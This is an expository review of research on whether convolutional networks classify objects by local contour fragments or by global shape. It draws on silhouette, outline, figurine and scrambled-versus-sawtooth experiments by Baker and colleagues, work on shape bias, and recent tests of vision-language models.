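# Do Convolutional Networks Recognize Objects by Local Contour Fragments or by Global Shape?

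## Local contours, global shape and how a convolutional network classifies

A convolutional network classifies an image by passing it through layers of small learned filters, each applied at every position. These networks took over object recognition after 2012, when AlexNet did far better than older methods in the field's main annual contest. Psychologists have since tested them much as they would test human observers, partly to understand the networks and partly because some neuroscientists use them as models of the visual brain. Much of this work concerns shape. People can recognize an object from little more than its shape, which includes both the bends, corners and straight runs along its edge and the way those pieces fit together. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, argued that networks use the local pieces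 but not their overall arrangement.

### From pixels to a label

VGG-19 is a good example because its design is very regular and many of the shape experiments use it. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, built it with nineteen layers of adjustable weights. It takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The first layer slides 64 filters across the image, each a 3-by-3 grid of weights. At every position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them, adds up the products and sets any negative total to zero. Each filter thus produces a map with high values wherever the image matches its pattern, which might be an edge at a certain angle. The network learns these patterns during training, when its weights are set.

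The second layer does the same thing to the first layer's maps. Each of its units combines a 3×3 block of values, each of which depends on 3×3 pixels, so the unit depends on a 5×5 patch of pixels, called its receptive field. A third such layer would widen the receptive field to 7×7. After every few layers, the network applies max pooling, which divides each map into 2×2 blocks and keeps only the largest value in each. Pooling halves the width of the map, so every later filter covers twice as much of the original image, but it discards where in the block the largest value was. VGG-19 pools five times. By the last of its sixteen convolutional layers, the receptive field, calculated layer by layer, is 252 pixels wide, which is wider than the image itself.

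The last pooling layer outputs a 7×7 grid with 512 numbers at each position, or 25,088 in all. Three fully connected layers follow, in which every unit has its own weight for every incoming number. The first two have 4,096 units each, and the last has 1,000, one for each category. Finally, the softmax turns the 1,000 scores from the last layer into probabilities that sum to one. If z<sub>i</sub> is the score for category i, the probability of category i is exp(z<sub>i</sub>) divided by the sum of exp(z<sub>j</sub>) over all the categories.

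The categories come from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The version that most of these networks learn from has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. During training, an algorithm compares the network's probabilities with the correct label for each image and adjusts the weights to raise the probability of that label. A network with no information would give each category a probability of 0.1%, which is the chance level in the experiments on shape. The usual score is top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five most probable answers. Random guessing would score 0.5%. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reports that a combination of several networks of a newer design missed the correct label on only 3.57% of test images. People miss it on about 5.1%, according to Baker and colleagues.

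### Why the design permits arrangement without requiring it

A convolutional network could in principle register how the parts of an object lie relative to one another, though different networks would do so in different ways. The first fully connected layer of VGG-19 has a separate weight for each feature at each of the 49 grid positions, and these account for about 103 million of the network's 144 million weights. A unit in that layer could respond to a curve at the upper left only when there is also a straight edge at the lower right. AlexNet, which has eight layers and much larger first-layer filters, also ends in fully connected layers that receive information about position.

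ResNet-50, which He and colleagues introduced, has no such stage. It averages each feature over its final 7×7 grid and sends only the averages to the output layer. This discards the grid position each feature came from. But the layer sizes imply that a unit on that grid has a receptive field more than 400 pixels wide, so one unit can combine a head on the left with a tail on the right before the averaging. Baker, Garrigan and colleagues (2023) doubt that networks learn abstract relations, but in *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* they grant that fully connected layers can become sensitive to a wide variety of relations between distant places in an image.

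Training does not require a network to use the arrangement of an object's parts, however. It rewards the correct label however the network arrives at it, and in ordinary photographs the parts and their arrangement nearly always point to the same label. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Local features and global shape information in object classification*, give the example of a hammer, whose claw has a distinctive curve and also sits behind the head at the top of the shaft. A network that has learned only the curve gets the same reward as one that has also learned where the claw sits. The same paper cites work by Brendel and Bethge, who trained networks to classify from an unordered collection of small patches and found performance very similar to that of the leading networks. High accuracy on ImageNet is thus weak evidence that a network uses arrangement. A wide receptive field is also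 weak evidence, because it only sets an upper limit on which pixels can affect a unit. A pixel in the far corner may reach the unit through weights so small that it makes no practical difference.

### Pieces of contour and the shape of the whole

An object's bounding contour is the edge that separates it from its background, as opposed to edges inside the object (such as a zebra's stripes) or in the background. A local contour feature is a property of a short stretch of edge, such as a corner, a curve or a straight segment, and can be measured without seeing the rest of the object. Global shape is how the object's parts and contour segments are arranged relative to one another across the whole object, so it cannot be measured from a single short stretch of edge.

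A square made of dots shows the difference between local contours and global shape. Baker and colleagues describe small green dots placed along the outline of a square. Each dot is round, and no short stretch of edge belongs to a square, yet the figure is a square. It would still be a square if the dots were red crosses, or if it were larger, smaller or elsewhere on the page, because only the spatial relations among the elements matter. Conversely, four right-angled corners and four straight lines scattered at random have all the local contour features of a square but do not form one. Convolution, which Baker and colleagues call "inherently a local process and a literal process", computes a weighted sum of the values around a point, and that sum depends directly on the color of the dots.

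The classic demonstration with natural objects comes from *Some Informational Aspects of Visual Perception* (Attneave, 1954). Attneave took the outline of a sleeping cat, picked out 38 points where it bends most sharply, and joined them with straight lines. The drawing still looks like a sleeping cat. Norman (2020) got the same result with a photograph of his own cat and 45 points. The straight lines change the local curvature almost everywhere but preserve the relative positions of the key points.

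Attneave had a different purpose. He wanted to show that the information in a contour is concentrated where it bends most. Later work mostly supports him. In *Perceptual saliency of points along the contour of everyday objects*, De Winter and Wagemans (2008) had 161 students mark the important points on outlines of 260 everyday objects. The points that many students chose usually lay close to a sharp bend, though students also marked a point more often when the part it belonged to stuck out further. De Winter and Wagemans also cite contrary evidence from Kennedy and Domander, who found that people identified broken outlines better when the surviving fragments lay between the bends. The straightened cat is recognizable whichever pieces of a contour carry the most information. Attneave's own qualification matters more here. Following his rule strictly would have meant marking the tip of every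 hair, so he started from a contour with the fur already smoothed away, which is how he thought people perceive a cat's outline.

### How far people rely on shape

The 2020 paper by Baker and colleagues collects several kinds of evidence that people recognize objects mainly by shape. Adults readily recognize objects in line drawings, which have no colour or surface texture. Twelve-month-old infants treat two items as two objects when they differ in shape, but not when they differ only in size or colour. Young children who learn a new word for an object extend it more readily to things of the same shape than to things that share some other property.

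Most of this evidence shows that people rely on shape more than on colour and texture. It does not by itself show that they rely on the arrangement of the parts more than on the parts themselves, since a child who matches two objects by shape could be matching a distinctive corner. The evidence for arrangement comes from the straightened cat, the square of dots and a century of similar demonstrations from Gestalt psychology. Peterson (2026), in *Gestalt Perception*, gives that school's central tenet as "The whole is different from the sum of its parts." People do not always need the whole, however. Jarvers and Neumann (2023), in *Shape-selective processing in deep networks*, point out that the outline of the ears may be enough to recognize a cat in a simple scene. On their account, the slower process by which the brain groups parts into a whole matters most when objects overlap or crowd together.

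### The local contour feature hypothesis

In a 2018 study, Baker and colleagues showed networks a black silhouette of a bear whose outline, much like Attneave's picture, consisted mostly of straight lines between key points. People recognized the bear at once, but VGG-19 gave the correct label a probability of 0.03%, below chance, and its five best guesses included "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch". These objects don't have a bear's overall shape, but they all have straight edges and a few short curves. Errors like these led Baker and colleagues to propose the local contour feature hypothesis, which organizes most of the later experiments. It holds that networks use which contour fragments are present but not how they are arranged. One bear is weak evidence, and an explanation devised after seeing the errors will naturally fit them. The hypothesis is useful because it makes predictions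 for new images.

If people recognize objects by global shape and convolutional networks by local contours, moving an object's parts to the wrong places while leaving most of its edges intact should make it hard for people to name but have little effect on a network. Cutting fine teeth into the edge while keeping every part in place should make the network fail but hardly trouble people. In the first test, which used six silhouettes, VGG-19 had the correct label in its top five for five of the scrambled objects and none of the toothed ones, while people did far better on the toothed ones.

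It is important that the predictions reverse between the two distortions. A network trained on photographs may fail on a black silhouette simply because it is bad at recognizing unfamiliar kinds of images. But that general weakness cannot easily explain why it copes with one distortion and fails on another when people show the opposite pattern. This argument assumes that the two distortions take the network about equally far from its training images, and there is no agreed way to measure that distance.

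### Using shape, containing it and being able to learn it

The question of whether networks "have" global shape combines three questions: what a trained network uses, what its layers contain and what it could learn. Different experiments answer each one.

Experimenters test what information a trained network uses by changing the images and checking how its labels change. A network that fails such a test may still contain the relevant information, with other cues overriding it. Baker and colleagues call this the latency problem, and they chose stimuli such as outlines and silhouettes to remove the competing cues.

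Researchers often use decoding to find out what a network's layers contain. They record a layer's output for many images and train a small separate classifier to recover some property from it. Jarvers and Neumann describe a study by Hermann and colleagues, who used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Decoders could recover both properties with high accuracy from the late layers of AlexNet and ResNet-50, but shape became harder to recover across AlexNet's fully connected layers and after ResNet-50's averaging step. This suggests that networks carry more information about shape than their answers reveal. The study does not show whether that information concerns the arrangement of contour fragments or only the fragments themselves. Decoding is also limited in what it can prove, because a powerful enough decoder would recover global shape even from the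 raw pixels.

In *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) reached a more favourable view of networks. They found that networks trained only on photographs matched people's judgements of shape on several standard sets of images, and became sensitive to properties such as whether two edges run parallel or converge. That result is compatible with the local contour feature hypothesis, at least if the edges are close together, because a network can be sensitive to the relation between neighbouring edges without using the layout of the whole object.

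Retraining can test what a network could learn. In restricted retraining, the experimenter trains an already trained network on a new task but changes only its last layer, so the network can use only the features it already has. Baker and colleagues use this to test what ordinary training has put into the network. To test what the architecture could acquire, they use unrestricted retraining, in which all the weights may change. A retrained network that succeeds also needs to succeed on new images that share the global shape but not the local features, since it may otherwise have found another shortcut. A failure is evidence only against the particular training set. In 2018 the same group suspected that no training regime would get a network to classify by global shape alone, but acknowledged that only experiments could settle the question.

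### Why shape bias does not settle the matter

The best-known measure of whether a classifier relies on shape or texture is shape bias. Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 images in which an object from one of sixteen classes has the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Shape bias is the fraction of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape's class or the texture's. People scored high, while the standard networks mostly followed texture.

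The fraction leaves out every image on which the classifier gave neither answer. A network that named the shape on 60 images, the texture on 40, and neither on the other 1,180 would have a shape bias of 60%. Jarvers and Neumann describe a further problem with the images themselves. The method that paints one object's texture onto another adjusts pixels until a neural network's internal responses match a target, so it may destroy shape features that networks use, or add texture features that people cannot see.

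The larger problem is that shape bias does not distinguish the use of local contours from the use of their arrangement. An image of a cat with elephant skin keeps the outline of the ears as well as the overall form, so a network that recognizes cats by two pointed curves anywhere in the picture will classify the image as a cat and score the same as one that uses the whole shape. Extra training can raise a network's shape bias considerably, but the network may only have switched from local texture to local contours. To find out how closely shape bias tracks the use of arrangement, researchers have had to run separate tests with pairs of different objects made from the same pieces. A low score is also inconclusive, because it shows that the network favors texture when texture and shape conflict, but not what it would do with shape if texture were absent.

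## Recognizing objects from silhouettes, outlines and glass figurines

A black silhouette has no colour, texture or background, so a network that names it correctly must be using its contour. In 2016, Kubilius and colleagues tested VGG-19, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet (a close copy of AlexNet) on drawings of 61 everyday objects, each shown in colour, in grey and as a silhouette. They chose the objects from a set of 260 that is standard in psychology, keeping those whose names exactly matched an ImageNet category. The networks correctly named 80 to 90% of the colour drawings, about 15 percentage points fewer of the grey ones and only about 40% of the silhouettes.

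Kubilius and colleagues saw this as a success, because the networks had trained only on photographs and people's scores declined in the same order. Ten people named each version of the drawings, seeing each picture for a tenth of a second. They were nearly perfect in colour, slightly worse in grey and considerably worse on silhouettes, where they still scored about 20 points higher than the networks. The networks also tended to fail on the silhouettes that people found hard. The paper concludes that networks "genuinely learn some abstract shape representations".

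The 40% depends partly on the answer format. The networks chose among only 61 names, while people chose from 657, which covered all 260 objects and their synonyms. Kubilius and colleagues acknowledge that a short list helps, since it is much easier to answer "iron" when "hat" is not an option. Still, a random guess would be right less than 2% of the time, so the networks were clearly using some information from the contour. It is hard to tell from their errors what that information was, because some wrong answers named objects with a similar shape, such as "grasshopper" for a bee, but others, such as "whistle" for a lion, did not.

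In 2018, Baker and colleagues ran four experiments in which they kept an object's shape but changed or removed its surface. The networks classified the images using all 1,000 ImageNet categories.

### Silhouettes with the wrong texture

The first experiment used 40 silhouettes, half of animals and half of man-made objects, each filled with the surface texture of a different object. A teapot had the dimples of a golf ball, and a camel had a zebra's stripes. VGG-19's first choice matched the shape for 5 of the 40 pictures and the texture for 4. Its top five choices included the shape for 8 pictures and the texture for 7, so for most pictures they included neither. The correct shape ranked 209th among the 1,000 categories on average, although people in pilot tests readily named all the objects by shape.

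VGG-19 did much better on artifacts than on animals. The correct shape was in its top five for 7 of the 20 artifacts but only 1 of the 20 animals, and the average probability it gave the correct shape was 17.9% for artifacts and 1.75% for animals. It rated the shape's label more probable than the texture's for 14 artifacts and only 3 animals. It still failed badly on some artifacts. For an airplane covered in otter fur, its top guesses were "hatchet", "nail" and "hook", and it gave "airplane" a probability of about two in a million.

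Baker and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the difference. A network may learn to discount the texture of artifacts because they come in many materials. A sofa can have any upholstery, whereas leopards have similar fur. Animals also bend and change pose, which makes their contours less reliable. Or the network may use only local pieces of contour, which are often distinctive in artifacts but similar across animals.

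Filling a silhouette with another object's texture complicates the test of shape, because the texture adds edges and evidence for a wrong answer. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used similar filled silhouettes to check their results from better-known images, in which one object is painted with another's surface. People again favoured shape. The networks favoured texture less than they had with the painted images, which fits the near tie that Baker and colleagues found, but Geirhos and colleagues warn that the filled silhouettes are much harder to interpret.

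### Glass figurines and outlines

Glass figurines lack the usual colour and texture of the things they depict but keep their solid form. Baker and colleagues collected photographs of 20 figurines, ten of animals and ten of objects, nearly all against plain backgrounds. Neither VGG-19 nor AlexNet ranked the correct label first for any of them. VGG-19 had the correct label in its top five for two, a grand piano and a great white shark, and AlexNet for none. VGG-19 labelled a goose "web site", an otter "oxygen mask" and a fox "chain".

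The glass surface can itself be misleading, however. ImageNet includes many glass objects, and "goblet", "vase" and "hourglass" were common wrong answers. VGG-19 probably recognized the first glass piano by luck, since it missed all five of the other glass pianos that Baker and colleagues tried, which had very similar overall shapes.

Outlines remove the misleading surface, since the paper is white both inside and outside the line. Baker and colleagues tested 40 of them, again half animals and half artifacts. Neither network's first choice was correct for any of them. The correct label was among VGG-19's top five answers for two outlines and among AlexNet's for one, even with "wine bottle" counted as correct for a beer bottle and "cup" for a coffee mug. The correct label ranked 328th on average. VGG-19's top five included "envelope" for 19 of the 40 outlines and "corkscrew" for 15. Baker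 and colleagues suspect that "envelope" was so common because a photograph of a white envelope with black lettering looks, up close, like thin black lines on white.

People named all these outlines without difficulty. Brain recordings also suggest that people need little extra effort to recognize drawings. *The Spatiotemporal Neural Dynamics of Object Recognition* reports that information about an object's category emerges about as quickly for abstract drawings as for colour photographs.

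Baker and colleagues also looked for weaker signs of shape recognition in the probabilities VGG-19 assigned. The correct label's probability was below the chance level of 0.1% for 28 of the 40 outlines. This is weak evidence that shape had no effect, because the probabilities sum to one, and when a few wrong labels have high probabilities, nearly all the others fall below 0.1%. A better check compared the correct label with the average of the 19 other labels in its group, animals or artifacts. The correct label had a higher probability than this average for 22 of the 40 outlines. Baker and colleagues took half as the chance level, but the true level is probably lower, because when a few labels have most of the probability, a label picked at random will usually fall below the average. The outlines may therefore have had a weak effect that this comparison missed.

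### Black, white and red silhouettes

The fourth experiment, an attempt to replicate the result of Kubilius and colleagues, used the same 40 silhouettes as the texture experiment, now in plain black on white. VGG-19 had the correct label in its top five for 20 silhouettes and ranked it first for 12 of those. AlexNet had it in its top five for 15. These results are close to the earlier 40%, but the scores are not directly comparable because this experiment allowed five guesses among 1,000 labels, while the earlier one allowed a single guess among 61.

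Baker and colleagues then recoloured the silhouettes and also traced their outlines. Including the texture experiment, they used five versions of the same 40 shapes.

| Version of the 40 shapes | Correct label in VGG-19's top five |
|---|---|
| Black on white | 20 |
| Red on white | 9 |
| Filled with another object's texture | 8 |
| White on black | 7 |
| Outline only | 3 |

The contours are the same in every row, so the differences must come from something other than shape. For instance, a red cannon was classified as a fire engine, while the black one was classified correctly. Baker and colleagues suggest that black works best because more objects in the training photographs are black than red or white, and because objects photographed against the sun look almost exactly like silhouettes.

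The table supports their view that surface appearance has far more influence on these networks than on people, who would ignore the colour of a silhouette. But it also makes the failures harder to interpret. With only the outlines as a test, VGG-19 would have seemed unable to recognize almost any of these 40 shapes, yet it could identify half of them when they were shown as black silhouettes.

### How the errors suggested the local contour feature hypothesis

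A score of 20 out of 40 is far above chance and needs explaining as much as the failures do. The network could distinguish the black silhouettes only by their contours, because they all have the same colour and background. But a silhouette preserves both the local pieces of the contour and their arrangement, so the score alone cannot show which the network used.

Baker and colleagues looked for an answer in the networks' errors. Their main example was the simplified bear that VGG-19 labelled "warplane". VGG-19's first choice for a porcupine was "bald eagle", with "vulture" and "ostrich" also ranked high. A porcupine doesn't have the overall shape of an eagle, but its spines make an edge rather like feathers. The labels for an electric guitar included "shovel", "hatchet" and "assault rifle". AlexNet labelled a lion "goose", with more than twice the confidence it assigned to any other label.

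The local contour feature hypothesis would also explain why artifacts were easier to recognize than animals. The curve of a French horn or the long thin tubes of a trombone can be enough to identify the object. Most animals have similar legs, backs and heads, and differ in proportions such as the length of the neck relative to the body. Some do have distinctive local features, such as a ram's horns.

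This explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. From black silhouettes, 13 of 20 artifacts were recognized, compared with 7 of 20 animals. If the two groups were equally easy, the probability of a gap at least this large would be about 11% by Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small counts. Some of the errors fit either account. For the glass shark, VGG-19 ranked "warplane", "hammerhead" and "airliner" above the correct label. Baker and colleagues point to the likeness between fins and wings, but a hammerhead is itself a shark, with much the same overall form. The pianos are also a problem for the hypothesis, because the curved lid that might have identified the first one was visible in two of the five that the network missed. Baker and colleagues therefore tested the hypothesis further by scrambling the parts of silhouettes and roughening their edges.

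### Outlines and figure-ground separation

The errors do not explain why outlines were much harder than silhouettes of the same objects. Baker and colleagues suggest that the networks lack figure-ground separation, the process by which people perceive which side of an edge the object is on. When a dark cup stands in front of a pale wall, people see the edge as belonging to the cup and the wall as continuing behind it. In drawings, they likewise see a closed line as the border of a solid object, even though the paper is white on both sides.

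A convolutional network has no obvious stage that interprets an outline as the boundary of a solid object. It may respond to the black line as if the line were the object, which would explain why VGG-19 labeled some outlines "hook", "safety pin" and "syringe". A silhouette largely avoids this problem because the object is a solid region and all the edges belong to its bounding contour. In a photograph or a glass figurine, the bounding contour appears among edges from highlights, markings and the background, and the network may have no way to give it priority.

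This explanation is incomplete, because VGG-19 gave "trombone" and "tandem bicycle" probabilities well above chance for outlines of those objects, which it should not have done if it processed them only as bent black wire. Filling in an outline also changes more than figure and ground. It adds a large dark mass to a mostly white picture, like that in a backlit photograph, so the rise from 3 correct to 20 could come from either change. Baker and colleagues considered whether outlines fail because they look flat, but silhouettes are just as flat and did far better, while the solid-looking figurines did badly.

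Kubilius and colleagues also noted that their networks were poor at separating objects from the background. In a 2014 competition, GoogLeNet included the correct label among its guesses for 93.3% of images but located the object correctly in only 73.6%. In their view, networks match human judgements of shape when the object is easy to extract from the image. Harder cases may need feedback from later layers to earlier ones, which these networks lack.

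### What failure on unfamiliar pictures shows

Geirhos and colleagues turned 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds into silhouettes and edge drawings. Four standard networks had classified every photograph correctly, but they did much worse than people on the silhouettes and worse still on the edge drawings. The errors therefore came from the change in the images, not from the objects themselves. But silhouettes and outlines look very unlike the photographs that the networks learned from, a difficulty that Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged. Networks generally cope badly with kinds of images they have not trained on, so the low scores might be weak evidence of how they use shape.

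Singer, Seeliger and colleagues (2022), in *From photos to sketches*, looked inside a network to find where its recognition of drawings fails. An artist drew 42 objects both as line drawings that closely followed the contours in the photographs and as looser sketches that distorted the contours and the sizes of some features. VGG-16, a slightly shallower relative of VGG-19, named 79% of the photographs, 14% of the drawings and 2% of the sketches, while people named 97%, 96% and 90%, respectively.

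Singer and colleagues then measured how different each layer's responses to each pair of objects were, and compared the patterns of differences across photographs, drawings and sketches. Two patterns match if objects that produce similar responses in photographs also do so in drawings. The match between photographs and drawings grew up to the fourth of the five pooling layers and then fell sharply. In the later layers, responses to drawings and sketches clustered together, apart from responses to photographs. The later responses to drawings still carried information about the objects. A simple classifier trained on a late layer's responses to drawings could tell natural objects from man-made ones in other drawings, but one trained on responses to photographs could not do so for drawings.

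Singer and colleagues conclude that the network represents drawings fairly well but makes mistakes when it turns that representation into a label. They tested this by retraining only the last three convolutional layers and the fully connected layers on about 51,000 drawings, after which the network did as well on the line drawings as on the photographs. The decoding study by Hermann and colleagues, *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), is consistent with this conclusion, since its decoders recovered shape from ResNet-50 with 66.2% accuracy just before the averaging step.

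These results seriously weaken the argument from failure, but they do not show that the information inside the network concerns global shape. A layer-by-layer calculation gives each unit in VGG-16's fourth pooling layer a receptive field of 100 pixels, less than half the width of the image. The features that photographs and drawings share in that layer could therefore be mostly contour fragments, which a careful line drawing reproduces accurately. The sketches provide stronger evidence, because the retrained network still did poorly on them even though they kept enough of each object's overall form for people to name 90%. The network thus failed on distorted contours even after it had learned to recognize drawings, as the local contour feature hypothesis would predict, though the sketches also had less detail than the line drawings.

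### How far the failures persist in current models

The gap between models and people on silhouettes has closed. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on 80 of Geirhos and colleagues' silhouettes, with sixteen categories to choose from. The original human observers had scored 71.9%, and 34 of the models did better. Among the vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in words, GPT-5.5 scored 76.2%, Claude Opus 4.8 78.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 82.1%. With 80 pictures, the margin of error is about nine points either way, so GPT-5.5 is roughly level with people and Gemini 3.1 Pro slightly ahead. The comparison also favours the models a little, because the people saw each silhouette for a fraction of a second and had 1.5 seconds to answer.

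The most surprising score is ResNet-50's 73.8%, because it was one of the four networks that had done much worse than people on these silhouettes in 2018. The difference probably comes from how Athreya and Malladi obtained its answers. They used the other 80 silhouettes to work out a typical internal response for each category, then assigned each test picture to the category with the nearest one, rather than using the network's own output layer. Like Singer and colleagues' retraining, this suggests that much of the early failure lay in the final step from features to labels. ConvNeXt-S, a more recent convolutional network, scored 80% by the same method.

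A silhouette preserves every local bend in the contour as well as the global shape, so Athreya and Malladi's claim that recognizing one "must rest on global shape completion" does not follow. Their comparison of errors is more informative. They measured whether each model failed on the same pictures as people, on a scale where zero is the overlap expected by chance and one is perfect agreement. Pairs of people averaged 0.49. ResNet-50 scored 0.32 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.39, so both often failed on pictures that people found easy or succeeded on ones that people found hard. GPT-5.5 scored 0.51 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.59, so their errors matched people's at least as closely as two people's errors matched each other on average.

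Drawings remain harder for models than silhouettes. In *O3SLM*, Gupta, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2025) found that large vision-language models still had a limited understanding of hand-drawn sketches, and attributed this to the lack of large training sets that combine sketches with photographs and text. A model they trained on such a set did substantially better at tasks such as finding and counting objects from sketches. This supports the view that unfamiliarity caused much of the early trouble with drawings.

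Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues (2026), in *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, set a harder task. They used 24 items, each shown as a photograph, a line drawing and a minimal figure built from a few simple shapes, such as a fish made of an ellipse and a triangle. For each picture, they ranked the 24 pictures in another style by how closely the network's internal responses to them matched its response to the original picture. A perfect network would always rank the matching item first, while random ranking would place it at 12.5 on average. The best network, DINOv3, gave the matching item an average rank of 2.2. Pajot and colleagues assumed a human score of 1, reasoning that anyone can recognize the drawings at once. The fish made of an ellipse and a triangle has almost none of a real fish's local contour but keeps its general layout, so DINOv3's result suggests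 some sensitivity to arrangement. However, DINOv3 is a vision transformer, not a convolutional network. Vision transformers can relate distant parts of an image directly, and DINOv3 had also learned from a far larger collection of images than ImageNet.

The largest remaining gap between models and people appears when the picture has no complete contour and the viewer has to assemble the object from scattered cues. *GestaltBench* (2026) tested three vision-language models on 60 such pictures, with the same questions and scoring for models and people. Qwen3.7-Plus recognized 30% of the hidden objects, GLM-5V-Turbo 28% and GPT-5.5 18%, while people recognized 67%. The human figure comes from only two people, and the answers were free-form, which is harder than choosing from sixteen categories. Even so, GPT-5.5 had matched people on silhouettes, which show the whole contour.

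## Scrambling an object's parts versus roughening its edge

In the black silhouettes, the pieces of a contour and their arrangement point to the same label, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the network used. Many comparisons of networks with people have the same weakness. Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2024) argue in *MindSet* that a model can predict human responses well for the wrong reasons whenever the images contain several cues to the answer, and that ruling this out requires experiments that manipulate the cues. Baker and colleagues (2018) did this for shape in the last experiment of their study. They took silhouettes that VGG-19 recognized and made two altered versions of each, one with the parts rearranged and one with a jagged edge.

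### The two distortions

The six objects were a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. Two came from the 40 silhouettes of the earlier experiments and four were new. VGG-19 had the correct label in its top five for all six. Baker and colleagues scrambled each object by moving its parts so that the overall contour no longer matched the label but most of the local edges survived. They roughened each object by cutting a sawtooth pattern along the bounding contour of the intact silhouette, leaving every part in place.

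When the parts were scrambled, the correct label stayed in VGG-19's top five for five of the six objects. The exception was the shirt, for which the network's guesses included "sweatshirt", "suit" and "bulletproof vest". Baker and colleagues had accepted "wine bottle" for the outline of a beer bottle, and by that standard "sweatshirt" would also count as correct. When the objects were given a sawtooth edge instead, the correct label was never in the top five, and its average rank was 96th out of 1,000.

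The probabilities show the same contrast. The correct label's average probability was 2.26 times as high for the intact objects as for the scrambled ones, and 58.7 times as high as for the sawtooth ones. The softmax takes exponentials of the network's scores, so the logarithms of these ratios show roughly how far the correct label's score fell relative to the other labels' scores. It fell by about 0.8 for scrambling and 4.1 for the sawtooth, or five times as much. These figures are only a rough guide to the typical object, since one or two high probabilities can dominate an average over six objects.

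Ten students named the scrambled objects and another ten named the sawtooth ones. Each group saw its six distorted pictures among 24 ordinary silhouettes. The students saw each picture for one second and then wrote down what it was. Afterwards they repeated the task with no time limit. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Object | Scrambled, 1 second | Scrambled, unlimited | Sawtooth, 1 second | Sawtooth, unlimited |
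|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camel | 40% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Hammer | 10% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Microphone | 40% | 30% | 90% | 100% |
| Warplane | 20% | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Shirt | 20% | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| Violin | 40% | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Average | 28.3% | 36.7% | 91.7% | 96.7% |

For the scrambled objects at one second, the paper gives 23.3% in its text but 28% in its abstract. The abstract's figure agrees with the results for the individual objects. The difference is three answers out of 60 and does not affect the argument.

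The students in the scrambled group named 96.7% of the ordinary silhouettes at one second, so they had no trouble with silhouettes in general. The six objects were also familiar enough that the other group named nearly all of them from the sawtooth versions. Baker and colleagues found no significant difference between scores on sawtooth and ordinary silhouettes, though with ten people per group they could have missed a small one. Extra time helped mainly with the scrambled camel and violin. Some of that gain may have come from practice, since the students had already seen every picture once.

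### A classifier that adds up fragments

A very simple classifier would produce much the same pattern as VGG-19. Suppose it has a few detectors, each of which responds to one kind of contour fragment and slides across the whole image. For each detector, the classifier keeps only the strongest response, wherever in the image it occurs. It then multiplies that response by a weight for the category and adds up the results:

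S<sub>c</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> w<sub>ck</sub> × max<sub>p</sub> r<sub>k</sub>(p)

Here r<sub>k</sub>(p) is the response of detector k at position p, w<sub>ck</sub> is the weight of that fragment for category c, and S<sub>c</sub> is the category's score. Taking the maximum over the whole image is an extreme version of VGG-19's max pooling, which takes it within small blocks. The table uses invented numbers for a hammer.

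| Fragment | Weight for "hammer" | Intact | Scrambled | Sawtooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve of the claw | 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Straight edge | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Square corner | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Score for "hammer" | | 5.3 | 5.3 | 2.2 |

The intact hammer's score is 3 × 0.9 + 1 × 1.0 + 2 × 0.8 = 5.3. If the claw moves to the bottom of the picture, its detector's response moves with it, but the maximum is still 0.9. The same is true of the other fragments, so scrambling leaves the score at 5.3.

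A sawtooth edge lowers every term because its pixels no longer match the detectors' patterns. Suppose the straight-edge detector covers two rows of four pixels, with black counting as 1 and white as 0. It subtracts the sum of the upper row from the sum of the lower row and divides by four. On a straight edge with black below and white above, the response is (4 − 0)/4 = 1. Now suppose the edge rises by one pixel in the first and third columns and drops by one pixel in the second and fourth. Each row then has two black pixels, and the response is (2 − 2)/4 = 0. Moving the detector up or down by one pixel raises the response to 0.5, the highest value anywhere on that edge. The claw and corner detectors also respond less strongly for the same reason, and the score falls to 2.2.

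VGG-19 did not behave exactly like this classifier, since scrambling cut the correct label's probability by a little over half. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that scrambling must also have disrupted some local features. Pulling two parts apart, for example, changes the contour where they met. That damage could explain the whole drop, but VGG-19 may also give some weight to arrangement through its fully connected layers. The experiment therefore shows that arrangement mattered much less than fragments for these silhouettes. It does not justify the abstract's stronger claim that such networks "have no access to global object shapes". Their 2023 description of the result, that scrambling had "little affected" the network's responses, is closer to the measured effect.

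### Six objects that the network already recognized

Six objects is a very small sample. VGG-19 recognized five of them when scrambled but not with a sawtooth edge, and no object showed the reverse pattern. If the two distortions were equally harmful, a five-to-none split in either direction would still happen one time in sixteen. The probabilities VGG-19 assigned to the correct labels are stronger evidence than this count, because they were on average 26 times higher for the scrambled objects than for the sawtooth ones.

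Baker and colleagues also chose the objects because VGG-19 already recognized them. They had little alternative, since testing whether a distortion destroys recognition requires objects the network can recognize undistorted. This choice cannot explain the contrast between the distortions, because the same six silhouettes went through both, but it does limit how far the result applies. A network that relies on fragments will mostly recognize objects with distinctive fragments, so choosing from its successes favours those objects. Five of the six were artifacts, which Baker and colleagues think have more distinctive local features than animals. Animals would therefore be a harder test, and a larger study later tested animal silhouettes.

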